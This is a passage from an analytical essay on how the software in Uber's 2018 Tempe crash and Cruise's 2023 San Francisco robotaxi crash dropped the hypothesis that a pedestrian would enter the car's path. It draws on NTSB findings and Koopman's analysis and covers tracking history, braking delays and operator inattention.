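The sensors detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The software predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions (its *tracking history*) and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was usually to continue along its lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. It could not calculate her speed or direction from the one remaining position, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the classification stayed the same for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane rather than cross the road.

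The pedestrian's earlier positions contained the missing information. The NTSB's distances imply that she was walking at about 5.5 feet per second. She entered the left lane, which is 13.6 feet wide, 3.9 seconds before the impact. Extending a straight line through her earlier positions would have correctly put her in the car's lane about 2.5 seconds later.

This fault comes closest to pruning and had much the same effect, although the software discarded the evidence for a hypothesis instead of the hypothesis itself. Each time the software relabeled the pedestrian, it returned to its starting assumptions, so it never used her several seconds of steady movement across the road to predict that she would keep crossing.

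The software also had trouble generating the hypothesis that someone might cross the road away from a crosswalk, because it did not assign that goal to anyone there. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian. It could not do the same for an object labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle". Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered these pedestrians, and their training included motorised dummies that simulated them.

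The changing labels could have been a reason to slow down, which would have given the sensors more time to gather evidence before the car arrived. The software instead kept to its planned speed while it switched between labels. The NTSB doesn't list this failure to seek evidence as a separate fault.

### Why the car held back its brakes

The software had recognised the danger by 1.2 seconds before the impact, but it did not act immediately. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about three quarters of what it could achieve on that road, or to change its braking force very abruptly. In an emergency, the software began *action suppression*, a one-second delay during which it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this delay, but the car gave no alert when it began.

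Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because the software might detect hazards that didn't exist and make the car brake or swerve violently. This was a reasonable concern, because needless emergency stops would make rear-end collisions more likely. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car, though the NTSB doesn't say whether hard braking preceded any of these.

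The one-second delay was dangerous when the hazard was real, because the car travelled about 60 feet in that time. A second rule then allowed the software to brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

Besides the delay and this rule, Uber's braking limits and the late recognition of the danger were also obstacles. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had begun braking at once, within the limits Uber had set, it would still have hit the woman at about 30 mph. Much of that remaining speed was due to the limit on how quickly braking force could increase. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. Both figures ignore any lag in the brakes. Recognising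 the danger earlier would have helped far more than loosening the limit.

### What it would take to keep the possibility open

The requirements below are an inference from the NTSB's findings. The NTSB doesn't describe software that would have kept considering the possibility that the object might enter the vehicle's path, regardless of how the object was classified.

The software would have to attach the record of positions to the object instead of to its label, so that changing the label from "vehicle" to "bicycle" didn't erase the record. It would also need a path into the car's lane among its predictions for every class, including "unknown". The kind of biased sampling described earlier for robots and traffic prediction could keep that path among a small set of predictions, but only if the model allowed that path.

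The car would then have to respond before a collision became the most likely outcome. When the woman entered the left lane, the car was 243 feet away and could have stopped within that distance by braking steadily at about 2.7 m/s², well below Uber's threshold for an emergency. Early on, even a small probability of a collision could justify easing off the accelerator, and the car could speed up again if the object stayed in its lane.

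This would cause false alarms, because most objects in the next lane stay there. Tracking history would reduce false alarms by distinguishing a person walking across the road from a parked van, which doesn't move sideways. Keeping the history should therefore reduce both missed hazards and false alarms, which lowering a threshold cannot do.

Uber made several of these changes after the crash. The new software kept the tracking history when the label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time to avoid her. The result doesn't show which change prevented the collision. Since the software classified her correctly, the simulation also didn't test whether the car would have stopped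 if the labels had kept changing.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, rather than the software, as the probable cause. Her mobile phone had distracted her from monitoring the road and the driving system. It was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site, or no later than about two seconds before the impact.

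According to the NTSB, Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber had no safety division and rarely checked the videos of its operators. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

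Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which system's command to follow if they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

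The software's one-second delay depended on an attentive operator, but the operator seems to have relied on the software. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in an experimental system that gives false alarms. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, because this left fewer safeguards if the operator failed to act.

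### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, set off from a traffic light beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing the road ahead against the signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the taxi, which also hit her.

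Cruise commissioned a law firm's investigation and a technical analysis of the crash, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the timelines from the two reports. About 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the woman, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could have led them to collide. However, the software didn't consider the possibility of that collision, which later mattered most.

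The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. The taxi's software then lost track of her and detected her only intermittently, even though she was a few feet away. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Half a second after she landed, the taxi detected an obstacle it could not reliably identify and began to brake. It hit her at 18.6 mph.

Cruise calls this collision unavoidable. Koopman points out that the taxi could have avoided her by braking at the moment she entered its lane, though that would have required an instant reaction. But a car that treated a person struck in the next lane as someone who might end up in its lane could have started braking two seconds earlier.

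The software next misclassified the collision as a side impact, although the taxi had hit the woman with its front bumper and run over her with a front wheel. Because of this error, the software directed the taxi to pull over to the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. The taxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then moved off and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again only because the software detected an unexplained difference in its wheel speeds.

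This movement resulted from a poor estimate of where the woman was. The estimate was poor partly because the body of the taxi blocked its laser sensors' view of her. Unlike in Tempe, an unstable label does not explain the error, because the software would have responded the same way to any object other than a vehicle.

The clearest failure here was not seeking evidence. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the taxi was already moving by then. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. Suppose driving with a person underneath is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane until someone checks. The threshold formula then implies that the taxi should wait whenever the chance of someone being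 there exceeds about one in 10,000. The chance is far higher after an unexplained collision with something that might be a person.

A car that waits can block traffic. Stalled Cruise taxis had done so before, and the company had faced heavy criticism for it. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design, but he offers no direct evidence.

### Exact mechanisms and unknown frequencies

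An accident investigation can identify the step at which a system dropped a hypothesis, sometimes to within a tenth of a second. The record of the Tempe crash shows that the sensors detected the woman in time. Better sensors alone might not have helped, because the software would still have discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

The same record doesn't show how often this happened. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. One fatal crash in 50,000 trips is compatible with a true rate between about one in 9,000 and one in two million. The fault itself may have been much more common than that. The software could have lost the history of many objects that never entered the car's path, and those drives wouldn't have been investigated because nothing happened on them.

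Records of near misses help a little. According to the *ODI Resume* (2025) with which NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation of Cruise, the company identified 1,113 reports of conflicts between its cars and pedestrians. Five of these were collisions, and three caused injuries. The figures don't show how many of the other 1,108 involved the software losing track of someone, or how many ended safely because the car slowed down.

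Accident reports also can't show how often caution prevented harm, because there is no accident to investigate when caution works. They don't record how many needless emergency stops Uber's one-second delay prevented, either. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

Investigators depend on the company they are investigating for much of their evidence. The day after the San Francisco crash, Cruise staff met regulators but did not tell them that the taxi had dragged the woman. They played or tried to play a video of this, but connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly. Parts of the technical analysis remain redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Cruise recalled the software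 in 950 vehicles and told NHTSA that an updated version would have kept the taxi still after the collision. Cruise has since stopped operating, so its cars will provide no further evidence on the road.
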